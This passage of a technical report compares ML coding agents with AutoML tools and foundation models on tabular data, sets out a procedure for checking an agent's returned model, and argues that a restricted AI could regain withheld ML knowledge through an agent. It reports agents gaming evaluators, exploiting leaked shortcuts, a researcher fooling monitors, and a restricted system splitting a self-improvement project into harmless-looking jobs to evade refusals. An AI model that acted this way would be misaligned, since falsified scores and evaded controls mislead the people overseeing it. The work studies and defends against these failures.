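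Their table of individual results also seems to have every label reversed in the column for whether AIDE beat the median. It has "False" for the bike rentals, where AIDE beat 92% of the entrants, and "True" for a competition in which it beat only 13%. The total is correct either way, because eight results lie on each side of the median.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent could beat a short run of a fixed tool in early 2024. It doesn't show which would have won given equal time, and both kinds of tool have improved a lot since then.

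### AutoGluon against a coding agent

A more recent study, *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to comparing agents and fixed tools on equal terms. It gave a coding agent, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.8 Flash, six hours for each of TabArena's 51 datasets. The agent could train and combine any models except TabFM, Google's own tabular foundation model. The study compared the agent's Elo rating with those of fixed tools, including versions of AutoGluon that had four hours per dataset.

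| Entry | All splits | Held-out split only |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM-Auto, Codex with Claude Opus 5 | 2013 | 1951 |
| TabFM-Auto, Antigravity with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1980 | 1792 |
| TabFM+ | 1856 | 1853 |
| TabFM | 1785 | 1790 |
| AutoGluon 1.5, "extreme" preset | 1668 | 1661 |
| AutoGluon 1.3 | 1490 | 1506 |
| Coding agent without TabFM | 1469 | Not reported |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1420 | 1393 |

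The coding agent beat tuned LightGBM but finished 21 points behind AutoGluon 1.3, too small a gap to show which is better. AutoGluon 1.5 was 200 points ahead of the agent, so the agent would win about 24% of comparisons with it. TabFM, which predicts without any search, scored 117 points above AutoGluon 1.5.

The agent's scripts suggest why it fell behind. Of its 51 final scripts, 45 used boosted trees, only six used a neural network, and 23 relied on a single type of model. AutoGluon combines different types of model by default because its developers know this usually helps. Fu and colleagues add that an agent choosing features, models and hyperparameters together must search a very large space. Chance differences between training runs can also hide a small improvement.

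Fu and colleagues tested the free coding agent only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a stronger language model might change the result. They also barred the agent from using TabFM, which might have been its best option. An agent working for the materials scientist could install and use a foundation model or AutoGluon. So the experiment mainly shows that writing and training ordinary models from scratch is a poor use of six hours on a plain table.

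Older comparisons have mixed results. *MLE-STAR* (2025) reports that its agent beat AutoGluon on three of four tabular tasks, but across 22 tasks the agent took an average of 14.1 hours to produce one solution on a machine with eight GPUs. Zhang and colleagues tested Statsformer, AutoGluon and an agent called AutoML-Agent on the same splits of the data. They ran AutoGluon on all eight datasets but AutoML-Agent on only three, because the agent needed too much computing. On one split of a bank-marketing dataset, the agent made a preprocessing error that led to severe overfitting. Statsformer did better than both, but the experiment is too small to rank agents against AutoGluon in general.

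### An agent working around a fixed model

Fu and colleagues built TabFM-Auto, the system at the top of the table, by combining an agent with the foundation model TabFM. The agent can change TabFM's settings and edit four functions, which clean the data, make features, choose the rows given to TabFM as context, and adjust its predictions. The surrounding program makes the calls to TabFM, so the agent can't switch to another model. A search ends after 96 evaluations or six hours on one H100 GPU. TabFM needs no training on a new dataset, so the agent gets the result of each change quickly.

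The agent contributes knowledge of what the columns mean. In a table of aerofoil noise measurements, for example, it recognised the columns for frequency, thickness and air speed and used them to compute the Strouhal number (frequency times thickness divided by speed). With this and similar features, the RMSE fell from 1.073 to 0.888. On the 17 datasets whose column names or descriptions identified real quantities, two versions of TabFM-Auto achieved average error reductions of 7.3% and 8.2%. On datasets with anonymous or generic columns, the reductions were 2.3% and 3.0%.

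The first column of the table may overstate the overall Elo gain. For each dataset, the agent developed its script on the training rows of one TabArena split. The other splits use some of those rows for testing, so their scores may be too high. The second column shows only the original split, whose test rows the agent did not use in its search. On that split, the version with Codex and Opus 5 still led TabFM by 160 points, but the lead of the version with Antigravity and Gemini fell from 194 points to 2. TabFM+, which adds generic features and averages several sets of predictions without using a language model, beat three of the five versions of TabFM-Auto.

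A single split gives noisy ratings, with confidence intervals of roughly 150 to 200 points in each direction. Fu and colleagues point out that TabFM-Auto's win rates against other methods were similar on the held-out split and the rest. The case for the agent is strongest for regression tasks, such as predicting a bulk modulus, because all five versions rated above TabFM in regression on the held-out split.

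An agent helps most when the useful information isn't yet in the table. Fu and colleagues also tested TabFM-Auto on the eight tabular competitions in MLE-bench, allowing up to 24 hours for each. One was the transparent-conductor competition described earlier, which supplies the atoms' coordinates in separate files. TabFM had an error of 0.0574 when it used only the main table. The agent, running on Opus 5, read the coordinate files and computed features such as the volume of the unit cell and the spread of the atoms' electronegativities. The error fell by 23% to 0.0444, enough for a gold medal.

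In a competition on predicting volcanic eruptions, the main table contains only each recording's ID and the time until the eruption. TabFM alone couldn't make a prediction because it had no features. The agent opened the seismic recordings and measured their energy in different frequency bands. Its final error was about a ninth of the next-best agent's in the comparison.

### Fixed tools as parts of agents

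An agent can also hand the whole training step to an AutoML library. In LightAutoDS-Tab, by Lapin and colleagues, a language model can either write machine-learning code itself or call one of two libraries, LightAutoML and FEDOT. If it calls a library, it only has to work out the settings from the user's request, and the library searches for a model as usual.

Lapin and colleagues tested the options on eight Kaggle datasets, converting every result to a score on which higher is better. LightAutoML averaged 0.839, while FEDOT and the model-written code both averaged 0.835. No option was best on every dataset, and the differences were small. The human medians averaged 0.836.

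AIDE's average in the same table is only 0.703, which is misleading because one of its eight results is missing and the average seems to count it as zero. Over the other seven datasets, AIDE averaged 0.808, compared with 0.832 for LightAutoML. More than half of that gap comes from one dataset on bank customers. The AIDE results also came from an earlier study that used GPT-4o, so the comparison is weak evidence that calling a library beats writing code.

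Sergazinov and colleagues combined the two in the opposite direction by adding agent-improved models to AutoGluon's usual library. These models were eight configurations of two neural networks with agent-written parts. AutoGluon included them in its final ensemble on 43 of 45 datasets, gave them 54% of the weight on average, and performed better with them than without them.

Some developers of fixed tools are now adding agents. AutoGluon has an agent front end, AutoGluon Assistant, and Sber AI Lab, which develops LightAutoML, helped to build LightAutoDS-Tab. A customer may therefore be unable to tell from a product's name whether a request goes straight to a fixed search or passes through a language model first, and would have to ask or look at what the software runs. The fixed tools also continue to improve. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, AutoGluon's rating rose from 1490 for version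 1.3 to 1612 for version 1.4 and 1668 for version 1.5.

### What it would cost for one table

The language-model fees are easy to estimate. Fu and colleagues paid about $17,600 for five versions of TabFM-Auto to search all 51 datasets, an average of $69 per search. That average covers two language models, and a particular search could cost much more or less. The simpler editing agent described earlier cost $20–50 per dataset.

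The estimates below for the table of 10,000 compounds assume that a computer with a good GPU costs $3 an hour and the scientist's time costs $60 an hour. With a fixed tool, she spends four hours using an existing library to turn formulas and crystal structures into columns, and one hour testing the result. With an agent, she spends three hours preparing the sandbox and the scoring code, and four hours reading and testing the final script. Each further search adds an hour of her time.

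| | Foundation model | AutoGluon | Agent, one search | Agent, three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Under 1 minute | Up to 4 hours | Up to 6 hours | Up to 18 hours |
| Computing | Under $1 | $12 | $18 | $54 |
| Language-model fees | None | None | $69 | $207 |
| Scientist's time | 5 hours, $300 | 5 hours, $300 | 7 hours, $420 | 9 hours, $540 |
| Total | About $300 | $312 | $507 | $801 |

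The scientist's time is the largest cost in every column, so the result depends mostly on how long she takes to prepare the features. If no library could read her crystal structures and she needed 16 hours instead of four, each fixed option would cost $720 more, and a single agent search would be the cheapest choice. If her data already included all the features she wanted, the fixed options would cost less than $100. A commercial user would also have to pay for a licence for a foundation model such as TabPFN-3.5.

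A foundation model is a sensible first step, even if an agent follows, because it is fast. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a result in which TabPFN matched tuned AutoML systems while running 230 times as fast. However, the BeyondArena results suggest that a foundation model may do less well on new chemical systems.

For a laboratory with 100 unrelated tables, the agent's computing and fees would come to $8,700, compared with at most $1,200 for AutoGluon. Someone would also have to read 100 different scripts, which would take 400 hours at four hours each. It would make more sense to use a fixed tool on every table and the agent only on the few where a small improvement matters.

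### Spread and reproducibility

Two runs of the same agent can produce quite different results. Sergazinov and colleagues had Claude Code write a search space for the same neural network five separate times, then tuned the network over each version on 45 datasets. All five versions beat the original search space, whose rating was set at 1000, but their ratings ranged from 1056 to 1182. The best would beat the worst in about 67% of comparisons, and the scientist who runs only one search might get either. Five attempts with Codex varied less.

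Runs can also fail completely, so *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) reports how often a run produced a valid submission as well as the median score. It ran each of ten open models five times on every task at each time limit, with limits between 4 and 20 minutes. Average results improved with more time, but for some models five runs were too few to show a clear trend.

A fixed tool's run is easier to repeat. The scientist can record the version, settings and random seed, although a time limit may still lead to a different result on a faster computer. She usually can't repeat an agent's search exactly, because the language model's output is partly random and its provider may change or withdraw the model. Sergazinov and colleagues recommend recording the agent's version and prompts.

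The finished script doesn't have this problem. Once the search is over, the scientist has ordinary code that she can store and run without the language model. Fu and colleagues evaluated their scripts this way, freezing each one and then refitting all its statistics to the training rows of every new split. When the scientist gets new measurements, she can rerun the same script and pay only for the computing. In effect, the agent has written a fixed pipeline for her, and she needs the agent again only if the problem changes.

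### Which to use

The evidence supports these rough rules:

| | Fixed tool or foundation model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | One table with usable columns | Formulas, recordings, images or several linked files that need special code |
| Novelty of the task | Predicting a number or category | Writing a new training method, or any task that existing tools don't cover |
| Budget | Many tables, or an answer within minutes | One valuable dataset and at least several hours |
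| Need for audit | Someone must be able to repeat the whole process | It is enough to review and store the final script |
| Consequence of error | Nobody has time to read new code, so a bug could go unnoticed | An expert will read the code and test the model on separate data |

A fixed tool can still fail, despite what the last two rows may suggest. AutoGluon will use a column that gives away the answer, and a foundation model may fail on data unlike its pretraining tables. But thousands of people run the same code, so someone has probably found its common faults. An agent writes a new script each time, and that script may contain a mistake nobody has seen before.

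If some rows favor a fixed tool and others favor an agent, it often helps to divide the work between them. A hospital that works with scans and has strict audit requirements could let an agent write the code that measures the scans, have an expert check that code, and then freeze it. A fixed tool could then make predictions from the measurements. The hospital might also have to keep patient records away from an outside company's language model.

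Automated model building doesn't require an agent when the data are a single table with good columns. A foundation model or a recent version of AutoGluon gives better results than the free coding agent that Fu and colleagues tested, in less time and without language-model fees. Asking a language model to predict the rows itself is even less attractive because, according to *The Illusion of Replacement*, boosted trees overtake it as labelled data accumulate and cost much less to run.

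Most other machine-learning work now needs either an agent or a person. Fu and colleagues count only eight tabular competitions among MLE-bench's 75. *ScienceFlow* reports medals in about 70% of the full set, which includes images, sound and text. Some fixed tools can handle standard images and text, but they can't adapt to an unfamiliar kind of file or do research engineering, such as writing a faster GPU kernel or post-training a language model.

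The materials scientist's job lies between these cases, since her target is a column in a table but much of her information is in formulas and crystal structures. She should start with a foundation model and features from an existing library, which would take an afternoon. If the error is still too large, she can give an agent one night to improve the features, with the foundation model and the scoring code fixed. She should choose between the library's features and the agent's on her validation rows, and use the test rows only once, on the better one.

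## Checking the model that comes back

Suppose the materials scientist gives an agent one night to improve her features, and in the morning it returns a script with a validation error of 13.6 gigapascals. The error on new compounds could be much higher for three reasons. The agent may have overfit to the validation data by trying so many scripts that the best one scored well partly by luck. The script may rely on label leakage. Or the agent may have gamed the evaluator by interfering with the scoring or exploiting a gap in it.

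An agent with a command line can overfit, use a leaking column, or game the evaluator. A fixed pipeline can overfit too, because it also picks a winner from many candidates, and it will use a leaking column if the table has one. It can't game the evaluator, because nothing in its search space can inspect or change the scoring code.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Any score measured on a limited number of rows is partly chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n validation rows has a standard deviation of

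σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an accuracy of 90% and 3,600 rows, σ is 0.5 percentage points.

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates that are all exactly 90% accurate, and their scores have independent noise with σ = 0.5 points. The expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51, so the best candidate will score about 90 + 2.51 × 0.5 = 91.25%. The extra 1.25 points are noise. Ten candidates would give a false gain of 0.77 points and 1,000 would give 1.62, so a longer search makes the problem only slightly worse. A small validation set does more harm, because with 400 rows σ is 1.5 points and the best of 100 candidates looks 3.8 points better than it is.

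In a real search, some candidates are better than others. If their true accuracies also vary, with standard deviation τ, the winner's score is too high by

eₖσ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where eₖ is the expected maximum for k candidates. With σ and τ both at 0.5, the best of 100 scores about 1.77 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead is real. Choosing by validation score is therefore still worthwhile.

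The overstatement is usually smaller when every candidate is scored on the same rows, because easy rows then raise all the scores and give no candidate an advantage. An agent that makes a new split for each script loses this protection.

### Gaps measured in agent searches

Toledo and colleagues measured how much relying on validation scores lowers agents' medal rates on MLE-bench Lite. If their agents had submitted the script with the best test score instead of the best validation score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher, depending on the search policy. When test scores guided the whole search as well, AIDE's medal rate rose by 16.6 points. In ordinary 24-hour runs, AIDE's validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. The gains from using test scores are upper limits, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck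 too.

The follow-up study suggests that most of this gap came from unreliable scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their agents 80% of the labelled rows for training, used 10% to guide the search and kept the last 10% for choosing the final script. They computed every score in a separate container. With this setup, test results improved throughout the 72 hours. Choosing the final script on the rows that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%, and choosing by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points. The researchers conclude that lucky splits and bugs had misled earlier agents, rather than overfitting to the validation data. In one case, a bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ruined the rest of the search. They expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

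Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested for overfitting in another way. A Claude agent searched for good models on eight datasets, seeing only its validation scores. A second agent then condensed the winning strategy into as few as 32 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from that description and the training data alone. The rebuilt models performed nearly as well as the originals. A description that short can't encode the chance patterns in thousands of validation rows, so the strategies must have worked for more general reasons.

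The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Models rebuilt from short descriptions lost this advantage. As a test for overfitting, rebuilding caught every checkpoint that exploited the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of those that did not.

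Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agent only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This worked as well as showing the full score, or better, and it limits how much the agent can learn about the validation rows. If N different histories of yes-or-no answers could have led to a model, then its validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ. After 50 submissions with seven improvements, N is about 14 million. With 5,000 validation rows, and a 5% chance of error shared among the seven improvements, the bound is 4.7 points. It would be 2.4 points for a model submitted without any feedback. These are worst-case limits, and the actual differences are usually much smaller.

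### When the data contain the answers

Hiding the validation labels doesn't help if other columns or rows reveal them. For *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three artificial tabular tasks with such a shortcut. Each agent tried to improve its score on a public test set, while the researchers held back another test set on which the shortcut failed.

In one task, several rows come from the same entity, such as a user or a device, and the target is

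y = β · x + bₑ + noise

where x holds the features, β their weights and bₑ an offset for entity e that the features don't reveal. The same entities appear in the training and public test sets, so a model can estimate bₑ by averaging an entity's training rows. The hidden set has only new entities. In the second task, the public test rows have near-duplicates in the training set with exactly the same target. The third task has random features and coin-flip labels, so an honest model can't do better than 50%.

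Two language models judged the runs of seven agents, and in 57.1% of their verdicts the final solution exploited the shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for shared entities, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips. In the two tasks with a numerical target, solutions that exploited the shortcut had a median RMSE 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.012 for the others. A written warning against leakage lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4.

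A model that relies on an entity's identifier is useless for new entities, whatever the agent intended. "Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these runs, since an engineer told only to get the best public score might well use the identifier, and a fixed pipeline would do so automatically if it were a column. But a further check of the runs flagged by both judges found that most of the agents usually recognised the problem as they exploited it.

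A secret test set won't expose every shortcut. If the scientist splits her table at random, related compounds will end up in both the training and test sets. So will any column that leaks the answer, such as the giver's username in MLE-bench's pizza competition. She has to ask which columns and which related compounds will be available when she uses the model.

### Gaming the evaluator

In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench it did so in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold. METR tried several warnings against cheating on one task, and they had almost no effect. METR knew of only one person who had done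 anything similar on its tasks, even though it paid its human testers for high scores.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication but had little reason to exaggerate the cheating.

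According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR also found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. The same newsletter reports 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covers a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, where rates run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model behind Fu and colleagues' free coding agent. Opus 5.5's rate on that tracker is 4.1%, less than half its CheatBench rate, so the results also depend heavily on the test. They don't measure how likely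 an ordinary overnight search is to go wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on a score the agent could have influenced.

### An acceptance procedure

The scientist can check for all three failures in six steps. The numbers in this example are made up.

1. **Keep a test set the delegate never sees.** As in the AIDE example, she keeps her 1,500 test rows on another computer, split by chemical system if necessary. She also makes sure the agent can't download the same values from a public source.

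2. **Rerun from a clean environment.** She copies the script, the training and validation rows and a list of packages into a new container with no internet connection, leaving behind any saved models or temporary files. The script trains again from the beginning. If the validation error is far from the reported 13.6 gigapascals, she finds out why before going further. Otherwise she gives the script the test compounds without their moduli, and her own code computes the error, which is 14.6.

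3. **Compare with a simple baseline.** A model that predicts the average modulus for every compound shows whether the script has learned anything. A foundation model with features from an existing library shows whether the agent was worth using. Suppose that model's error is 15.4, so the script is better by 0.8. If the difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 12 across compounds, the standard error is 12/√1,500 = 0.31, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 0.2 to 1.4. Compounds from one chemical system tend to have similar errors, so with a split by system she should resample whole systems to get a fair interval.

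4. **Read the code for leakage.** For every feature, she asks whether its value would exist for a compound nobody has measured. She also checks that the script computes averages, scales and feature selections from the training rows only. If removing one column makes the error jump, she finds out where that column came from. Another useful test is to shuffle the training moduli and run the script again. The new model should do no better than predicting the average, and if it does, the script is probably getting answers from somewhere else.

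5. **Repeat with new seeds.** She trains the script five times and reports the average and the spread, not the best result. If the errors range from 14.2 to 15.1, a difference of 0.2 from another model means little. This measures only the variation in training. To find out how much luck the agent's search involved, she would have to repeat the search as well.

6. **Check what else the run touched.** She compares the data and scoring files with copies made before the search, then looks for new files outside the working folder, programs still running, unexpected network connections and unexplained charges. The log should be somewhere the agent can't edit. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher playing the part of an AI model disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks this would be very hard for current models, partly because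 monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

The last step applies even if the model passes all the others, because an agent can build an accurate model and still change something else along the way. For a fixed pipeline that runs locally, confirming that the tool wrote only to its output folder usually takes a minute.

If the scientist finds a fault in step 4 and has the agent fix it, she must reuse the test rows. Reusing them once does little harm. The better of two equally good scripts will appear about 0.56 standard deviations too good, but after 20 rounds of fixing and testing, the best would appear 1.87 too good. She could keep 500 of the 1,500 rows in reserve for a final check.

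### How much there is to check

A fixed tool's code needs careful review only once per version, so for each new table the scientist mainly has to check her columns, the split and the settings. Every agent search produces a new script that she has to read.

Suppose a laboratory would need 40 hours to review a fixed tool plus half an hour per table to check the columns, or four hours per table to review an agent's script. The fixed tool would take less total checking time for 12 or more tables. If the laboratory relied on a review that other people had already done, the fixed tool would take less time from the first table.

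A language model can do some of the reading. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, language models read every run for attempts to game the score, and each finding that counted was checked by hand against the commands, the instructions and the grader. Eleven cases were too borderline to count. In 2025, METR searched for gaming by looking at unusually high scores and by having a language model read the runs. Both methods produced many false alarms, and when compared on the same runs, each missed cases that the other found. METR's staff sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code closely to tell cheating from a clever solution.

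The scientist can reduce the amount of code she has to check by giving the agent less to write. If the agent is allowed to change only the function that computes features, she might have to read 100 new lines instead of 1,000. When she later reruns the approved script to retrain the model on new measurements, she has to check only the new data.

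## When the caller is meant to know no machine learning

The materials scientist can check her delegate's work because she understands some machine learning or can hire someone who does. Suppose instead that the caller is a restricted system that a company built to design new materials and kept ignorant of machine learning. The company wants the system to get accurate models from the same tools without learning how to do machine learning itself.

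Nobody seems to have built a system like this that is capable enough for the restriction to matter, so the case for it rests mostly on argument.

### Why keep a system ignorant

The most developed version of the idea concerns knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant discuss systems that learn human preferences or imitate human thinking. One of their examples of a human model is a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of an outcome.

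Their main argument is about independent checks. Suppose engineers review a city transit network designed by an advanced system. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to the engineers is probably good. If it can also predict what the engineers will approve, it may produce a design that only looks good, because that may be easier to find than one that is good. This resembles overfitting to validation data, with the engineers' approval in place of the validation score.

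Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a mistake left a system optimising some goal without limit, they would prefer an abstract goal such as solving puzzles to one closely tied to human preferences. With a goal tied to human preferences, a flipped sign could make the system pursue what people most want to avoid. Knowledge of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activities or manipulate the people who run it.

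They don't think these arguments are decisive. A system without human models may be less useful, and one with them may outperform it. Keeping a system completely ignorant of people is also hard, since even the description of a transit problem contains information about the people who will use the trains.

A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on problems from science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the system's internal computations to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. One advantage is that it may be easier to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people than to tell harmless reasoning about people from manipulation. Critics reply that developers would have to give up human feedback on how the system reasons, which might be a better safeguard. A much more capable system might also start learning about people by itself,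 for instance to gain more resources.

Developers could apply the same idea to self-improvement expertise. A system that doesn't know how to train neural networks would find it hard to design a successor, plan changes to its own weights or work out how its monitors operate. If a bug gave it a harmful goal, it would have fewer ways to become more capable. Inspectors could also treat any reasoning about neural networks as a warning sign, whereas in a system that trains networks every day they would have to tell a plan for a bulk-modulus model from a plan for a successor.

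Machine-learning knowledge is harder to define. The weighted sum that the materials scientist could fit to her table is ordinary linear regression, which most physicists learn. The calculus, probability and programming behind neural networks are also part of a scientific education. A developer could withhold practical knowledge, such as how to build a transformer or choose an optimiser, but a system that is very good at science might rediscover some of it, so withholding it may only delay the system.

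### Why it would still need trained models

Modern science uses trained models for many tasks that would otherwise take too long. Suppose the restricted system needs to screen a million hypothetical compounds by bulk modulus. Computing each value from quantum mechanics takes 10 processor-hours, so the full screen would take 10 million. A trained model could rank all the compounds in minutes, and the system could then run the full calculation on only the best thousand, which would take 10,000 processor-hours.

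The company's engineers could train each model themselves and give the system only the finished model. They could use an ML agent to do this, as long as its code and explanations didn't reach the system. But the system would then have to wait for a person whenever it needed a new model, which might be several times a day.

Calling an AutoML tool is faster. With a fixed pipeline, the machine-learning knowledge stays in code that the system never reads. But a product's name may not show whether it uses an agent, so the company would have to check before connecting the tool.

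### The argument against giving it an agent

The argument has five steps, and only some of them have experimental support:

1. What a system can bring about depends on what it can call as well as on what it knows. Someone who has never learned long division can still divide with a calculator. This is close to a definition and hardly needs testing.
2. Withholding a skill therefore limits what the system can bring about only if none of its tools supplies that skill. This follows from the first step.
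3. An ML agent supplies a wide range of machine-learning skills. Researchers have tested this directly. Agents can build predictive models, post-train language models and speed up training code, although they are still poor at inventing new methods.
4. A caller can use these skills without having them, because an agent accepts a goal in ordinary words. People already use agents this way, but there seems to be no published test with a restricted AI system as the caller.
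5. A restricted system with access to an ML agent therefore regains much of the ability that its developers withheld. This is a conclusion from the other steps, not an experimental result.

The argument can also be put in terms of sets. Let K be the tasks the restricted system can do alone, T the tasks its tool can do, and D the tasks it can describe in a form the tool accepts. Together they can do at least

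K ∪ (T ∩ D)

which means everything in K plus everything in both T and D. Withholding machine-learning knowledge makes K smaller. With a fixed pipeline, T is also small, because the tool can only train models of certain types on tables. With an agent that accepts free text, T and D are both large, so the combination can do far more than the restricted system could alone.

The formula includes "at least" because two systems can sometimes do together what neither can do alone. In the volcano competition described earlier, for example, Google's foundation model had no features to work with until an agent computed them from the seismic recordings.

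*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) supports the first step. It argues that a computer system can develop a capability by building another system that provides it, without changing itself. The distinction people naturally draw between learning to program and programming a machine therefore need not apply to a computer system. In the same way, a restricted system could bring about a more capable successor.

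This is also a known weakness of STEM AI. A system that reasons only about science could still create another model that reasons about people.

### How the withheld ability could return

The most direct way around the restriction is for the agent to do the machine learning itself. Suppose the restricted system asks for a program that proposes better alloys than it can. The agent might fine-tune a language model on materials papers, connect it to a simulator and return the result. Developers who test only the restricted system would find that it still knows no machine learning, and would miss that it now has a program that does its job better.

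The agent can also pass on knowledge of machine learning, because it normally returns its code, logs and explanations along with a model. A script that trains a graph neural network on the bulk moduli shows how to arrange the layers, which optimiser to use and how to change the learning rate during training. The log records which changes helped, and the agent can answer questions about why. All this is useful to a human customer, but it can teach the restricted system the subject it is meant not to know, even if every model the system requests is harmless.

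If the tool returns neither code nor explanations, the caller may still learn about machine learning by sending many different tables and recording which algorithm wins on each. At 14 bits per winner, as in the earlier AutoML example, a thousand calls would reveal at most 14,000 bits, or about 300 words of uncompressed text. The true amount is probably much lower, since the same few algorithms would often win. The predictions contain more data, but most of it is about compounds rather than machine learning.

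Learning from results also requires memory. Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, so a released system can be fixed software that does its work without learning anything new. The company could freeze the restricted system's weights and delete its notes after each job. The system would then lose any lessons about algorithms between jobs, but it would also lose anything useful it had learned about materials.

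### Evidence from models kept ignorant of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to this argument, although the subject they withheld was biology. They removed documents on topics that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

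To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of multiple-choice questions on the withheld topics. Many of the questions were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. They therefore added a harder test, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

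The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by further training. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after training on 305 million tokens of the withheld kind of text, which took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. By comparison, a few hundred training steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. If the same holds for machine learning, an agent that gained access to the restricted system's weights might need a long time to restore the missing knowledge.

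Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all performed well when the prompt included the abstract. A single passage could make up for the missing knowledge, at least for one question.

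The researchers found that circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, was a partial remedy. Models trained this way resisted answering the questions even when given a passage containing the answer. However, no model withstood a combined attack in which the researchers fine-tuned it and then supplied the passage. Developers could try circuit breaking to keep a restricted system from using machine-learning text, but they would have to preserve the understanding of statistics that it needs for science.

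This is good evidence that filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using facts it reads later, but weaker evidence about expertise. Picking the right answer from an abstract takes one step, while building a better AI system takes many connected decisions. A caller also might not understand a long training script well enough to change it. On the other hand, the experiment supplied only text, while an ML agent can also do the work, so the caller doesn't need to understand it.

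O'Brien and colleagues add that a language model with a search tool may give a malicious person little extra help, because that person could use the tool directly. This is less reassuring for a restricted system, because the system itself isn't supposed to have the knowledge. They also suggest that a provider could use the effect by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users. Similarly, the company could control what knowledge its system has by controlling what it can read, but only if it also controls what the system's tools return.

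There is less evidence about combining systems that are each safe on their own. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which language models often behaved unsafely once they had retrieval tools. This suggests that testing a model alone can miss problems, but Yu and colleagues' work doesn't involve machine-learning expertise.

A direct test would start with a model trained without machine-learning text. Researchers could give it a fixed AutoML tool, an agent that returns only predictions, or an agent that also returns its code, and measure how good an AI system the model obtains with each. Comparing the two agents would show how much the code adds. Examining the model afterward without the tools would show how much it had learned.

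### Objections and replies

A caller that knows no machine learning is less likely to attempt self-improvement deliberately. It can't request a larger neural network if it has no concept of one, or an improved copy of itself if it doesn't know that it is a trained model. But a system that designs alloys could naturally request "a program that answers questions about alloys better than I do", and the agent can supply the technical plan. Even a fixed tool requires some vocabulary, since the caller must understand what a target column and an error metric are to order a bulk-modulus model.

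The agent's developers could train it to refuse to help build more capable AI systems. That might stop an explicit request, but the caller could divide the project into ordinary jobs, such as speeding up a training script, cleaning a collection of papers and writing a test of materials knowledge. An agent that refused all such jobs would be a poor machine-learning engineer. To refuse only those that were part of such a project, it would have to recognize how they fit together, and it might have no record of the earlier ones. The caller might not mean to deceive the agent, since engineers normally divide large projects into parts.

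Limits on computing power apply whatever the caller knows, and they can rule out some projects completely. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that comes to

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

An H100 GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 660 days to train even this fairly small model from scratch, so a tool that allows one GPU for 24 hours can't do it.

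But many improvements need far less computing power. Ten hours on one GPU were enough for the agents in PostTrainBench to make small language models much better at calling functions, and MLExpert's scaffold improved a small model without any training. Explaining how to train a network takes almost no computing power. A limit on computing power is therefore a useful extra safeguard against the agent doing the work, but it does little to stop the agent from giving the caller knowledge.

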